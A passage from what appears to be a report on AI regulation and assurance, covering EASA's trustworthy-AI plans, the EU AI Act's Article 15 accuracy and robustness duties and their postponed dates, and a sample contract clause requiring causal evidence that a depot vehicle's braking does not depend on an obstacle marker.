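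EASA has separately proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Its plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, bases it on Issue 02. Neither the plan nor the announcement of Issue 03 mentions causal dependence, but both are short, so an applicant should check the detailed objectives for their system.

The AI Act applies to many kinds of products and services. Article 15 of the text the EU adopted in 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. In the instructions for use, the provider must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the provider may use backups or fail-safe plans to achieve this. The article sets no maximum failure rate and does not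 require evidence of causal dependence.

These duties do not apply yet because the amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

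An organization that wants causal evidence will therefore probably have to ask for it in its own contract or safety requirements. For the depot vehicle, the requirement could read, "When an obstacle is ahead, removing the marker shall lower the share of runs with timely braking by no more than 0.5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, in every listed lighting and floor condition." The retrained vehicle would fail this requirement because it missed 2% of unmarked obstacles and none of the marked ones.
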